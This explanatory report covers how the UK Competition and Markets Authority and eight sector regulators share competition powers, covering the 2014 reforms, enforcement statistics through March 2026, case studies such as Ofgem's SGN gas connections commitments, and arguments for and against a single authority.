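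A firm that an authority finds in breach can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal reviews the merits of the decision as well as the procedure, and it can also review the fine. Because the same tribunal hears appeals against decisions by the CMA and all eight regulators, it can correct differences in how they read the law. But it can do so only after an authority has made a decision, so appeals offer no remedy when no authority opens a case.

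### Pressure to use the powers

Ministers can also make a stronger threat against a regulator that neglects its powers. Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the Secretary of State can make an order removing a sector regulator's shared powers if the Secretary of State considers it appropriate for promoting competition for the benefit of consumers. The order can cover the prohibitions, the market powers or both. The Secretary of State must first consult the regulator, the CMA and, in some cases, devolved ministers, and then bodies that represent the regulated firms and their customers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

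Niamh Dunne's *Recasting competition concurrency under the enterprise and regulatory reform act 2013* (2014) treats removing a regulator's competition powers as the ultimate sanction for continuing to underuse them. As in Ting's model, the threat may make regulators work harder, but only if they believe it. The sanction is also blunt, because a minister cannot remove the powers for just one market within a regulator's sector. Removing them for the whole sector would leave the CMA to do the work without a partner that holds the same powers. The CMA could still act for the sector's customers, but it might have less time for their industry.

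Regulators also face milder pressure from publicity, because the CMA must publish an assessment of how the shared arrangements have worked after each financial year. The assessment must include any case in which a regulator could have used the Competition Act but decided that its other powers were more appropriate. However, the CMA leads the arrangements it assesses and consults the regulators on a draft, so the report is not an outside audit.

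The CMA and the eight regulators also meet in a forum called the UK Competition Network (UKCN). They compare experience and discuss how to find cases, but the allocation rules still determine which authority handles each case. At a workshop in October 2025, regulators discussed where to look for evidence of breaches and how to weigh potential cases against other work. The CMA described how it screens procurement data for signs that bidders have rigged a contract.

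The CMA has a separate memorandum with each regulator that sets out practical details, such as how they exchange information and lend each other staff. A regulator with few competition specialists can borrow one for a single investigation, which may be cheaper than keeping a full team for occasional cases. The memorandum between the CMA and Ofcom supplements the regulations and guidance. Most of the memoranda date from 2015 or 2016, and in 2024 the CMA planned to update them.

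### Looser rules for market studies

The detailed procedure above applies only to the Competition Act prohibitions. The CMA and the relevant regulator must consult each other before starting a market study or making a reference. Once one has begun work on a matter, the other may not use the same powers on it. A regulator that makes a reference must give the CMA information and assistance. But the 2014 regulations set no timetable for settling disputes over market studies, and they do not require an exchange of drafts or provide a takeover procedure.

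If a regulator makes a reference, the CMA has to carry out the investigation, which takes 12 to 24 months and a large team. In its 2024 review, the CMA proposed that regulators share their early thinking and drafts with it, but it preferred to include this in the memoranda and saw no case yet for new statutory rules.

Regulators can avoid even the duty to consult by reviewing a market under their own sector's legislation. The Payment Systems Regulator did this when it examined the fees that Mastercard and Visa charge. Such reviews can be much like market studies, so two authorities could examine similar issues without either breaking the rules.

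In January 2026 the government proposed replacing market studies and investigations with a single review by the CMA. A sector regulator could then recommend a review but would lose its only means of forcing the CMA to examine a market. This would give the CMA more control over its workload.

### Gas connections: a case that ended in commitments

SGN owns the gas distribution networks in Scotland and part of southern England. A business that wants a new high-pressure connection can pay SGN to build the pipe, hire another company or build it itself. If SGN does not build it, SGN or an independent gas transporter normally has to adopt the finished pipe, taking over ownership and maintenance, or the connection cannot go ahead. SGN therefore competed for construction work while deciding whether to accept rivals' pipes into its own network.

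In October 2018 SGN announced that it did not adopt other companies' connections at pressures above 7 bar. Ofgem opened an investigation in March 2024. According to its *Notice of Decision to accept binding Commitments from Scotia Gas Network Limited* (2025), Ofgem was concerned that SGN had abused a dominant position by refusing access to an essential network or by treating equivalent transactions differently. SGN replied that an accident on a high-pressure pipe could injure people and cut off supplies, and that the industry had no safety standards for adopting such pipes.

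SGN said in December 2024 that it was willing to offer commitments, submitted a first version in April 2025 and revised it in July. It promised to maintain and publicise a process for assessing whether a pipe is suitable for adoption, to train staff and to report to Ofgem each year. The process addressed the safety argument by having each pipe inspected instead of refusing them all. Ofgem invited comments in September, received one supportive response and accepted the commitments on 2 December 2025. They last for five years, according to Ofgem's *Scotia Gas Network Gas (SGN) group* (2025).

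If SGN breaks its promises without a reasonable excuse, Ofgem can fine it or ask a court to enforce them. But Ofgem did not find that SGN had broken the law, so other network owners have a warning from the case but no ruling. The investigation took almost 21 months, and more than seven years passed between the start of the policy and the remedy. Ofgem never issued a statement of objections, so the CMA could in principle have taken over the case at any point before it closed.

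### Recurring payments: a case that nobody opened

The second case concerns *commercial variable recurring payments*, a new technology that lets customers give a trusted company continuing access to manage payments on their behalf. An industry body, the UK Payments Initiative, was developing a central model for the access fee. A centrally set fee may raise questions under Chapter I when the firms using it might otherwise compete on price.

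In January 2026 the FCA and the PSR announced that they would not prioritise a Competition Act investigation into the fee at that stage. They had consulted the CMA, which confirmed that it did not intend to take a different position. The CMA considered the two regulators better placed to decide because of their expertise, their leading role in this kind of payment and their close contact with the industry about the pricing. It also wanted to avoid deterring firms from a joint project that could benefit customers.

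The payment firms needed an answer from the CMA as well as the two regulators, because any of the three authorities might otherwise have sought to open a case. Their joint position removed that uncertainty, but it was a decision about priorities, which does not make the fee lawful, and the authorities kept the option to reconsider.

The agreement also made the CMA less likely to notice anything the FCA and the PSR had missed. The CMA avoided repeating their work by basing its position on the information in their statement, but both regulators were helping to introduce the payment scheme whose pricing they declined to investigate.

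## Why did sector regulators rarely use these powers before 2014?

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, published its *Review of the UK's Competition Landscape* in March 2010, ten years after the Competition Act took effect. The review counts 79 decisions under the Act on whether firms had broken the law, made by four sector regulators and the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT). The OFT reached an *infringement decision*, a formal finding of a breach, in more than half of its cases, while the four regulators did so in two out of 36.

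| Authority | Breach found | No breach found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Fair Trading | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Ofcom and its predecessor, Oftel | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Office of Rail Regulation | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Ofgem | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ofwat | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four sector regulators together | 2 | 34 | 36 |

Ofgem and the rail regulator had each made one infringement decision. Ofgem's was against National Grid, whose contracts had made it harder for other companies to enter the market, and the rail regulator's was against EWS, a freight company. National Grid's fine was £15 million after appeals and EWS's was £4.1 million, according to *A competition regime for growth*, a 2011 consultation by the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills.

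### What the counts can show

The table shows that sector regulators seldom found breaches. Nobody knows how many breaches occurred, so the table cannot show whether regulators overlooked any.

The gap between the regulators and the OFT is also smaller when similar cases are compared. All of the regulators' decisions concerned abuse of dominance, while most of the OFT's infringement decisions concerned cartels and other agreements. By March 2011 the OFT had found 25 infringements, but BIS classed only four of them as abuse of dominance, compared with two for the regulators. Abuse is also harder to prove. A cartel member can apply for *leniency*, handing over evidence in return for immunity, but a dominant firm acting alone has no partner to report it.

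The absence of cartel cases is harder to excuse. Large parts of the energy and telecoms markets were competitive, so firms there could have colluded. The OFT received 31 leniency applications in 2008–09 alone, yet the regulators did not formally publicise to firms in their own industries that they could seek leniency by confessing to a cartel. This may be partly why the regulators found no cartels.

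Ofcom's 23 decisions without a breach could reflect timid enforcement or a series of weak complaints that it examined properly. The number of decisions is also disputable. Firms and complainants had brought 42 appeals by 2010, and in ten of them the dispute was over whether the authority had made an appealable decision. The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in five of those ten that it had.

Counts of decisions also leave out deterrence. The OFT's research suggested that each decision on abuse of dominance led firms to abandon or change at least four other potential abuses, and that each cartel decision deterred at least five cartels. The sector regulators did not try to measure this effect. In the Oxera article on the origins of the shared powers, Jon Stern argues that firms may behave better simply because a regulator holds such powers. He also warns that it is very difficult to specify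 what would have happened without a given case. This deterrence depends on firms believing that the regulator will act, and they had reason to doubt that after only two findings in ten years.

BIS called the regulators' low number of cases "surprising", since their industries included many of the country's most dominant firms. It also set out an innocent explanation: these firms faced closer scrutiny than others, the government had broken up some of the old monopolies, and regulators often had faster ways to solve a problem. But Holland and Luoma's *Decision-Making Powers and Institutional Design in Competition Cases* points out that the European Commission regularly brought prominent cases in regulated industries, which counts against the idea that there was little to find. Firms in Britain's regulated industries may have complied with competition law better than those in the rest of Europe,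 but nobody had shown that they did.

### Why regulators avoided Competition Act cases

The National Audit Office asked the regulators why they brought so few cases. Their main answers were that cases took too long, breaches were hard to prove and the work used up scarce staff. An investigation could last several years, during which important questions about the industry stayed open and the staff on the case were unavailable for other work. The firm under investigation was usually rich and had strong commercial reasons to resist, and the audit office recorded the phrase "war of attrition" as a description of the resulting dispute.

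At that time, a decision usually led to an appeal. The firm might get its fine reduced or overturned, and until the appeal ended it could delay paying and perhaps keep profiting from the conduct. About 60% of appeals to the tribunal ended within a year, and another 35% within three years. The two that took longer were both against sector regulators, whose decisions the tribunal had sent back for more work. The auditors thought these two cases were unusual, but the risk of one like them could be enough to make the licence route look safer to a small competition team.

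Regulatory powers were also often quicker to use, and they could do more for customers when the harm was spread thinly across many of them. In telecoms, Ofcom sometimes had no choice, because a company could bring a dispute in a form that obliged the regulator to use its regulatory powers. Regulated firms also had a reason to prefer detailed rules. BIS observed that a firm required to behave in a specific way runs no risk of a competition challenge for doing so.

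Choosing the licence could therefore be sensible in any single case, but an infringement decision also guides other industries and makes it easier for victims to sue for damages. A rail regulator that spent years establishing a precedent would have paid for it from a budget meant for rail, while energy and telecoms customers shared the benefit. If every regulator made the choice that suited its own budget, competition law would develop slowly in all of their industries. BIS also worried that detailed rules would stay in force after markets became competitive, when they could dampen innovation and favour large firms better able to cope with them.

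### Why they seldom referred markets

Regulators made even less use of the market investigation reference, which then went to the Competition Commission. Officials had planned for about four references a year, three from the OFT and one from a regulator. In the roughly seven years to early 2010 there were ten, nine from the OFT and one from the rail regulator.

The regulators told the auditors that they would lose control over the outcome if they made a reference, since the Competition Commission would choose the remedies. They feared that a body unfamiliar with the industry might give competition too much weight against other public interests. They also expected a long process, during which investors might hold back. BIS suggested that an investigation could also look like a judgement on the regulator, which had helped to shape the market. The National Audit Office treated this as an argument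 for making references, because a regulator may find it difficult to criticise its own work.

The concern about delay had some basis. The Competition Commission had expected to finish each investigation in 11 to 14 months, and all but one took longer. It had expected a cost of £1.25 million, but the groceries investigation cost £5.06 million.

Regulators often found it more attractive to threaten a reference than to make one. In a review that began in December 2003, Ofcom found problems in BT's local network serious enough to justify a reference. BT offered more than 230 undertakings, including the separation of Openreach, and Ofcom accepted them instead. After its 2008 investigation of household energy, Ofgem used the same threat to press suppliers to accept licence changes that would help customers switch. Ofgem's process took 18 months from start to remedies.

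The rail regulator did refer the train leasing market to the Competition Commission, after the Department for Transport raised concerns about monopoly power. The regulator's own review took nine months, and the Commission's investigation took up to two years more. Ofcom's review lasted just over two and a half years, so avoiding a reference did not always save much time, though it did leave the regulator in control of the remedy. The auditors also thought that the threat of a reference became less credible the longer a regulator went without making one.

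### Nobody managed the whole system

The National Audit Office thought the individual authorities performed well, and they also ranked well internationally. Its main criticism was of the system as a whole. Five government departments oversaw different competition bodies, and none was responsible for all of them. Officials met in a Concurrency Working Party to discuss practical arrangements, but nobody managed staff or budgets across the system.

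Of the regime's 372 competition staff, 265 worked at the OFT, 78 at the Competition Commission, 21 at Ofcom, and about four each at the rail and water regulators. Ofgem had no fixed number because it assembled a team for each case. Staffing did not match the workload. The Competition Commission's caseload fell from 17 in mid-2007 to five in early 2009, leaving it with spare staff. It lent seven people to the OFT during this period and 11 at other times. The auditors found only four other loans in the regime since 2005.

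A regulator with four competition staff could therefore receive a well-documented complaint that mattered to other industries too, and have nobody free to investigate it.

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which had most of the country's competition investigators, could have taken competition cases in regulated industries, but by custom each sector regulator took the cases in its own industry. *Concurrency is it the dawn of a new day* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2014) reports that Lord Currie, the first chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority, said the OFT had itself been reluctant to act in those industries, partly because it lacked resources. Holland and Luoma suggest that the OFT may have concentrated on unregulated industries because dedicated regulators already covered the others.

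The regulators preferred their licence powers, and the OFT left their industries largely to them. This resembles the problem in Ting's model, where each agency does less because another could do the work. But the evidence is recollection and inference, since nobody has published a list of cases that the OFT turned down. The OFT would have struggled to make one. BIS acknowledged that the OFT might never hear of a competition problem that a regulator had dealt with under sector rules, so it could not check whether those rules were the right choice.

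The auditors recommended that the government examine whether regulators had the right incentives to bring cases. They also wanted every regulator to consider market references regularly, and suggested a shared network of competition experts who could move where there was work. For cartels, they suggested the OFT might lead in every sector, with specialists on loan from the sector regulators.

### Earlier reviews had left the system alone

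In 2006 the Department of Trade and Industry and the Treasury reviewed the shared powers. They found that some regulators preferred sector rules because those rules could target a particular activity more precisely, while others, including Ofcom and the rail regulator, had used competition law. The departments recommended better joint working but left the law unchanged.

A House of Lords committee (2007) went further in its report on economic regulators. It wanted utility regulators to bring more cases to the competition authorities, especially cases likely to set useful precedents. It noted that some complainants believed a regulator could be so involved in running an industry as it stood that it paid too little attention to competition. The committee proposed letting complainants ask for the OFT to lead instead. But it recommended keeping the shared powers, and suggested extending them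 to regulators that did similar work but lacked them.

In *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Regulators*, the minister Vadera (2008) agreed that regulators should consider using competition law more actively, but concluded that the arrangements had worked well and needed no change. Complainants could already ask for the OFT to handle a case, although the authorities would decide between themselves who took it. The committee had also wanted the regulators' joint group to have a secretariat and publish its minutes, but Vadera replied that the group was effective partly because it was informal. Two years later, the auditors found that the regulators had still made only two infringement decisions between them.

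### Keep the powers or withdraw them?

In March 2011 BIS consulted on merging the OFT and the Competition Commission into what became the CMA, and asked whether the regulators should keep their shared powers. Withdrawing them would have simplified the system and brought Britain into line with most other countries. A single authority might also have brought more cases and applied the law more consistently.

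BIS nevertheless preferred to keep concurrency. It feared that a central authority would lack the regulators' knowledge of their industries, and that firms would have to deal with two bodies pursuing different aims. It also expected regulators without competition powers to rely even more heavily on sector rules. The consultation drew 115 submissions, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The table shows the main options, respondents' positions and what the government decided in March 2012.

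| Option | Who supported it | Who opposed or doubted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the shared powers | Some regulated firms and academics | The regulators, the OFT, most lawyers and the CBI, a business group | Rejected |
| Require regulators to use competition law wherever they have a choice | A minority, including the law firm Eversheds, which allowed exceptions | Most of those who commented | Replaced by a duty to consider it first |
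| Allow joint investigations, or oblige the CMA to act when a regulator asks | Little clear support, though regulators wanted access to CMA staff | The OFT and the City of London Law Society | Rejected in favour of closer cooperation |
| Let the CMA take over a regulator's case | Most others who commented, including the City of London Law Society | The regulators, while the CBI called it "not ideal" | Adopted, with limits |
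| Make the CMA review regulated markets regularly | Little clear support, though National Grid saw some value as a check | The OFT, the Competition Commission and the regulators | Rejected |

The regulators said that they had used competition law where it was appropriate, and that without the powers they could not recruit and keep qualified staff. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but most lawyers who responded also thought their choices were reasonable. The same lawyers criticised how the regulators ran the cases they brought. The OFT was uneasy about the small number of cases and the division of responsibility, but it did not ask for sole charge. Some critics wanted to end the shared powers only for particular regulators or in the parts of an industry that had become competitive.

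Views on the stronger proposals depended on who would lose control. Regulators wanted help from the CMA's staff but did not want the CMA to take over their cases. The OFT worried that requests for help would disrupt investigations by the CMA, its successor. The International Chamber of Commerce UK argued that a duty to share information would not work unless the CMA could also take over cases. BIS accepted the takeover power as a backstop and expected the CMA to use it rarely. BIS also intended the CMA's annual report to help Parliament hold all the authorities to account.

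Both sides had weak evidence about whether bringing so few cases harmed consumers. In 2010 Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, said that consumers were missing out on potential benefits because regulators brought too few cases. In 2012 BIS conceded that there was "little firm case study evidence" that regulators had wrongly declined to enforce the Competition Act. To find an example, someone would have had to reopen a problem that a regulator had settled under its licence powers and show that a competition case would have turned out better. The official reviews had mostly counted decisions and asked the authorities for their reasons.

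This uncertainty made withdrawal hard to justify. If the regulators had neglected good cases, transferring their powers would have helped customers only if the central authority then took those cases up, and the OFT's own reluctance gave little assurance of that. But the regulators' rare use of their competition powers also weakened the argument that they needed an integrated set of powers. Keeping concurrency and adding pressure on regulators was a smaller step than abolishing it, and ministers could still withdraw the powers later. BIS thought the new duty to consider competition law first was unlikely to produce a large increase in cases, though it expected there might be some increase over time.

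## What did the 2014 reforms change?

After April 2014 the CMA and the sector regulators worked together more closely, and the regulators found more breaches of competition law, though still few. Eight regulators made a total of eight infringement decisions in the ten years after the reforms, up from two in the ten years before. The increase has since faded, and in the year to March 2026 neither the regulators nor the CMA made any infringement decisions in the regulated industries.

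### What the auditors found in 2016

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, returned to the subject in *The UK competition regime* (2016), less than two years after the CMA took over, and thought coordination had improved. In June 2014 Ofgem had referred the whole energy market to the CMA, which commentators told the auditors would have been difficult to imagine before the reforms. CMA staff had helped Ofgem, the rail regulator and the Civil Aviation Authority with enforcement cases, and the government had given the CMA an extra £4 million for 2014–15 to support work in regulated industries.

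An early Ofgem case followed the kind of route the reformers had hoped for. Ofgem reviewed the market for electricity connections in 2014 and opened a Competition Act investigation because of what it learned. The case ended in 2016 with commitments from the network company SSE.

But the auditors also found problems that better meetings could not fix. Several government departments still oversaw the regulators, as they had in 2010, and each regulator had its own legislation and source of funding. While the CMA was setting up, some regulators offered salaries 50% higher for equivalent competition jobs. Over two years, 38 people left the CMA or its predecessors for sector regulators, and fewer than a third as many moved the other way. The CMA spent about £2.2 million of its new funding on higher pay and on recruiting specialists. Some of this movement spread expertise to regulators that were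 building new teams, but public bodies were also using public money to outbid one another for staff.

The auditors counted only nine secondments between competition bodies in three years, although some teams were clearly small enough to need the help. The CMA had 375 competition staff, Ofgem 170, Ofcom 132 and the FCA 62, while the regulators for payments, aviation, rail and water had between five and 13 each. These figures overstate the staff available for cases, because they also include people who worked on competition policy. The auditors warned that some regulators might be unable to handle a complex investigation. Some regulators also said that the UKCN was not yet a genuinely collaborative body, because the CMA typically led on most issues.

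By 2015 the reforms had not produced more enforcement. The sector regulators completed eight Competition Act cases between 2010 and 2015 and found no breach in any of them. These results are only early evidence, because a typical investigation opened after April 2014 would not have finished by then.

The shortage of cases also extended well beyond the sector regulators. In 2014 the German competition authorities concluded nearly six times as many cases as the British ones, and the French four times as many, with similar resources for enforcement. Differences in law make such comparisons rough. But lawyers and others told the auditors that firms in Britain had strong incentives to fight a decision in court, which could make authorities cautious. One called Britain the best jurisdiction in the world for defending a competition case. Closer cooperation between the CMA and the regulators could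 do little to change those incentives.

### Eight infringement decisions in ten years

The CMA reviewed the shared powers itself in 2023 and 2024. It received 13 written responses from regulators, companies, trade bodies and legal advisers, held a roundtable, met people with experience of the system, and listed the cases and market studies completed since the reforms. None of this could show how many good cases the regulators had passed over, a gap in the evidence that had also concerned the government in 2012.

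The table below counts the work listed in the CMA's review, published in December 2024.

| Authority | Infringement decisions | Commitments decisions | Market studies | Market investigation references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FCA | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ofgem | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment Systems Regulator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office of Rail and Road | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
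| Ofwat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern Ireland utility regulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight sector regulators | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| CMA, in the same industries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The regulators averaged one infringement decision each per decade, and three of them made none. The CMA reports three enforcement cases by the rail and water regulators combined in its text but names four in its list: Freightliner, the Railway Assessment Centre Forum, Bristol Water and Thames Water. All four ended in commitments, so the discrepancy does not affect the number of infringement decisions.

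The rise from two decisions to eight is an improvement, as the CMA says, but the regulators' powers had also grown. The FCA and the PSR gained competition powers only in April 2015, and in 2010 the aviation regulator could apply competition law to air traffic services but not to airports. These three made four of the eight decisions, including the aviation regulator's 2016 decision on parking at East Midlands Airport. Ofcom and Ofgem made the other four. Both already had competition powers at the start of the decade before the reforms, but Ofcom's covered post only from 2011, and two of its three decisions concerned post and parcels.

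Excluding decisions by regulators with new or wider powers, the count is therefore two in each decade. With figures this low, a change of approach at a single regulator can affect the comparison. Ofcom and its predecessor found no breach in 23 decisions up to 2010, and Ofcom then found three. The rail regulator went from one infringement decision to none.

The number of market investigation references from sector regulators hardly changed. The CMA counts two in the ten years to 2011 and three, on energy, investment consultants and cloud computing, in the ten years to 2024.

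The CMA's unused power to take over a regulator's case did not directly contribute to these results, though the threat of it may have helped when the CMA raised concerns about consistency. Critics of concurrency mainly complained that cases were never opened, and the power was poorly suited to fixing that because the CMA can only take over a case that a regulator has already opened.

### How disuse feeds on itself

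A regulator that seldom enforces competition law finds it harder to do so the next time. The CMA calls this a "reinforcing cycle" and describes the steps in its 2024 review. Specialists are reluctant to join or stay at a regulator that has no competition cases for them. When a promising case arrives, the regulator has to retrain its staff in the procedure or hire outside lawyers, either of which makes the case more expensive. Its managers then have another reason to choose licence enforcement instead, which leaves the remaining specialists even longer without a case.

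The effect can be severe at the average rate of use. If a regulator runs one two-year case every ten years, eight years pass between cases. An investigator could join after one case closes and leave before the next opens, without ever working on a competition investigation.

Even a large regulator can struggle to keep enough competition expertise. Ofgem had about 1,500 staff and used its competition powers more than most regulators, but told the CMA that it had found this difficult. Its investigators handle every kind of enforcement, so when Ofgem has no suitable Competition Act case, they work on breaches of energy rules and get no practice in competition law. Ofgem also struggled to recruit people with the skills, so it decided to train its own staff.

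Senior managers can strengthen the cycle. Several people told the CMA that a regulator's willingness to bring cases depended heavily on how much its leaders valued competition enforcement. A chief executive who has never overseen such a case may be unsure what it would achieve, particularly during an emergency. When wholesale energy prices soared, Ofgem had to move staff to deal with the consequences, and a case that might deter misconduct years later was hard to justify.

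The decisions loosely fit this account. Ofcom and the FCA, which have the most staff with relevant skills, made five of the eight infringement decisions. But they also oversee large markets with many competing firms, whereas much of the water industry consists of regional monopolies. Their bigger teams may have helped them make more decisions, and they may also have hired more staff because they had more suitable cases. The aviation regulator and Ofgem each made one decision, though the aviation regulator's team was small and Ofgem's was large.

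The auditors had suggested in 2016 that the government consider pooling enforcement staff across the regulators. The CMA examined the idea in its review and rejected it because a pool would have to be large to be useful, would be costly to run, and would have members who knew less about each industry. Taking specialists away from a regulator might also leave nobody there to spot the next case. The CMA preferred secondments, and had counted about 20 active in 2023–24. It asked the regulators to lend staff to one another and to exchange staff with the CMA, so that specialists with no case at their own regulator could stay in practice by working on cases elsewhere.

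Regulators can also do more to find cases. The rail regulator keeps a small dedicated competition team, so colleagues know where to report suspicions, and brings in other staff when the team's workload grows. This arrangement helped the regulator run three market studies but produced no infringement decisions. The FCA added competition case studies to its training for new supervisors and looked at whether its existing data could reveal breaches. It has since opened more investigations, which suggests that a regulator with enough money and interest can break the cycle.

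The CMA suggested extending the aviation regulator's shared powers to flights, since the regulator already oversees airlines' safety and enforces passengers' rights. This would give its specialists more potential cases. The CMA made its suggestion conditional on the regulator also receiving more resources, without which it would have nobody to carry out the new responsibility.

### The record to March 2026

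The CMA publishes annual figures for the industries in which it shares powers. They combine its own cases with those of the regulators.

| Year to March | New investigations | Ended in an infringement decision | Ended in commitments | Closed without full resolution | Open at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
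| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Enforcement has shifted towards the CMA, though the combined totals do not show this. The CMA made both infringement findings in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual report on concurrency for 2025* (2025). In one case, traders at five banks had shared sensitive information about British government bonds in private chatrooms, and four of the banks agreed to pay fines totalling more than £104 million. In the other, sports broadcasters and producers had exchanged details of what they paid freelancers, and four companies agreed to pay fines totalling £4.2 million. In each case, one participant escaped a fine because it had alerted the CMA. No sector regulator had made an infringement decision since the FCA's case on international money transfers in 2023.

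In the following year, only two of the eight sector regulators used their enforcement powers, according to the CMA's 2026 report. Ofgem closed its gas connections case by accepting commitments. The FCA opened all four of the year's new investigations, all of which concern how customers fund and use PayPal's digital wallet. At the end of March 2026, the FCA was running seven of the eight open Competition Act cases, and the CMA was running the other, an investigation of Google's advertising technology.

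Regulators also stopped using milder measures. A regulator that suspects a problem can send a firm a letter explaining the law or requesting a specific change. The FCA sent 103 such letters between 2015 and the CMA's 2024 review. In 2025–26 the CMA sent 39, but neither it nor any regulator sent one in the regulated industries. Only the CMA used the shared powers to study markets that year, although the regulators continued to review markets under their own legislation.

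Secondments also appear to have fallen, from about 20 in 2023–24 to three between the CMA and the regulators in 2025–26. Part of the drop is because the latest figure covers only secondments for projects described in the report.

Regulators had a duty to consider competition law first. Over the seven years, the CMA recorded only three decisions in which a regulator could have used its Competition Act powers but chose its other powers as more appropriate. This may mean that the regulators almost always chose well, or that they had in effect already chosen their powers when they decided how to describe a problem and which team should examine it. The PSR, for example, had not yet taken the step that formally triggers the duty when it told the CMA that it considered its regulatory powers the best way to deal with Mastercard's and Visa's fees.

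The latest figures show how much the system had come to depend on one regulator. But one poor year does not establish a trend, and a single large case can change the totals. The government had also told regulators to support economic growth and reduce burdens on business, which may have made them more selective.

Customers and rival firms can also bring claims for damages without waiting for an authority to act. Retailers are pursuing Mastercard and Visa over card fees in claims worth more than £1 billion, and the PSR has joined the proceedings to share its knowledge of the industry. Such claims can fill gaps in public enforcement, but not in every industry. A claimant argued that six water companies had abused their dominance by understating how often they caused pollution. The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let the case proceed because water legislation excludes certain private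 claims, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the claimant's appeal in March 2026.

### Would a single authority have done better?

A minority of participants in the CMA's review wanted the CMA alone to enforce competition law and order market investigations. They argued that sector regulators have many other duties, so competition can easily become a low priority. They also said that regulators depend on firms' ongoing cooperation, which makes it awkward to accuse those firms of breaking the law. A few participants said they had seen regulators consider firms' interests when deciding whether to use their competition powers.

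These critics blamed the CMA as well as the regulators. They thought it also held back in regulated industries because each industry had its own regulator. This is the problem in Ting's model, where each agency leaves work to the other. Like the officials who described the OFT's reluctance before 2014, the critics were drawing on their experience and did not offer a count of neglected cases.

The CMA concluded that a sole authority would probably bring fewer cases, though its arguments vary in strength. It leads the current system and answers to Parliament for its success, so it had a reason to find that the system worked. But it was also turning down the chance to hold the powers alone, which makes its view somewhat more credible than that of a regulator defending its own position.

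Its most direct evidence was the rise from two infringement decisions to eight. But the regulators shared the powers in both periods, so the figures show at most that concurrency worked better after the reforms than before, not whether a sole authority would have done better still.

The CMA also argued that the regulators add capacity, but that depends on what happens to their budgets. Elsewhere in the review, the CMA assumes that without the regulators' powers, it would receive the resources they currently spend on them. No capacity would then be lost, and the CMA conceded that one large team might be more efficient. Its argument about priorities is stronger. A regulator may bring a case, such as Ofgem's investigation of high-pressure gas connections, that matters in its industry but would never reach the top of a national list. Each such case can also set a precedent for others.

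Sector knowledge is harder to transfer than money, because regulators work with the same firms every day and their staff can recognise conduct that an outsider would miss. Regulators could pass on what they notice without holding competition powers. The CMA replied that people who have run competition cases are better at recognising a potential one, and that they apply the same thinking to other work. Ofcom, for instance, uses similar economic analysis to decide whether a telecoms company needs special rules and whether it holds a dominant position under the Competition Act. Without the powers, a regulator might not employ people with this experience.

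The CMA expects firms to behave better if their sector regulator can also fine them under competition law. The FCA said that many firms changed their conduct after receiving one of its letters, and did so sooner than they would have under a formal investigation. UK Finance, which represents the banks, agreed that the threat of action could deter firms. Neither claim is a measurement, but a trade body has little reason to exaggerate how well a regulator deters its members.

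Financial services come closer to a test of the reforms. Until April 2015 no financial regulator shared the Competition Act powers, so only the economy-wide authority could use them. According to the National Audit Office, the OFT and CMA found only three breaches in the sector between 2001 and 2015, despite serious and long-running misconduct. In 2013 the European Commission fined financial institutions €1.71 billion for cartels in interest rate derivatives, particularly in London markets. After the FCA and PSR gained the powers, they made three infringement decisions, and the CMA brought its case against the bond traders.

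This comparison counts against the idea that a sole authority would have filled the gap, but it is not conclusive. The European Commission took many of the largest cases while Britain belonged to the EU, which left fewer for the OFT, and the British authorities had to take on more after Brexit. Finance also had a powerful regulator before 2015, and the OFT may have deferred to it even though that regulator could not enforce the Competition Act.

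The CMA has also chosen advance rules over competition cases, as critics complain the sector regulators do. In August 2024 it closed Competition Act investigations into Apple's and Google's app stores, partly because a new law would let it set rules for the largest technology companies. It expected those powers to deal with the problems more completely than separate cases could, and Ofcom's reasoning on BT's ducts and poles was similar. Authorities seem to prefer advance rules when they can set them, whether they oversee one industry or all of them, and transferring powers to the CMA would not remove that preference.

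A third possibility is to merge the competition authority with the regulators. The Netherlands combined its competition authority with its telecoms and consumer regulators in April 2013. Spain followed in October with a broader merger that included energy, telecoms and several other industries. A merged body doesn't need to negotiate over who takes a case, and it can move specialists between competition and licence work, which should help them stay in practice. But its leaders still have to choose between the two kinds of work, and an energy crisis could push competition cases aside, as it did at Ofgem. If they chose badly, no other national authority would have the same powers to step in.

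The National Audit Office's figures for competition fines, adjusted to 2015 prices, allow a rough comparison.

| Country | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | £84.0m | £395.5m | £45.8m |
| Netherlands | £31.5m | £13.1m | £1.8m |
| UK | £61.6m | £2.9m | £0.4m |

In both countries that merged their regulators, fines were lower in 2014, after the mergers, than in 2012. Fines fell even further in Britain, which had kept its regulators separate but was creating the CMA at the time. Fines vary greatly from year to year, and these figures cover every industry. They give no sign that mergers lead to more enforcement in the short term, and they don't measure the effects over a decade.

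This evidence does not make a strong case for withdrawing the regulators' powers. It gives more support to a narrower concern that several regulators use their powers too rarely to stay competent in them. The CMA might reasonably lead cases for those regulators and borrow their industry experts. The CMA's review allows for this when a case fits the CMA's own priorities, but lower-priority cases would stay with the regulators, who are least able to run them.

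### Fewer regulators and a new kind of market review

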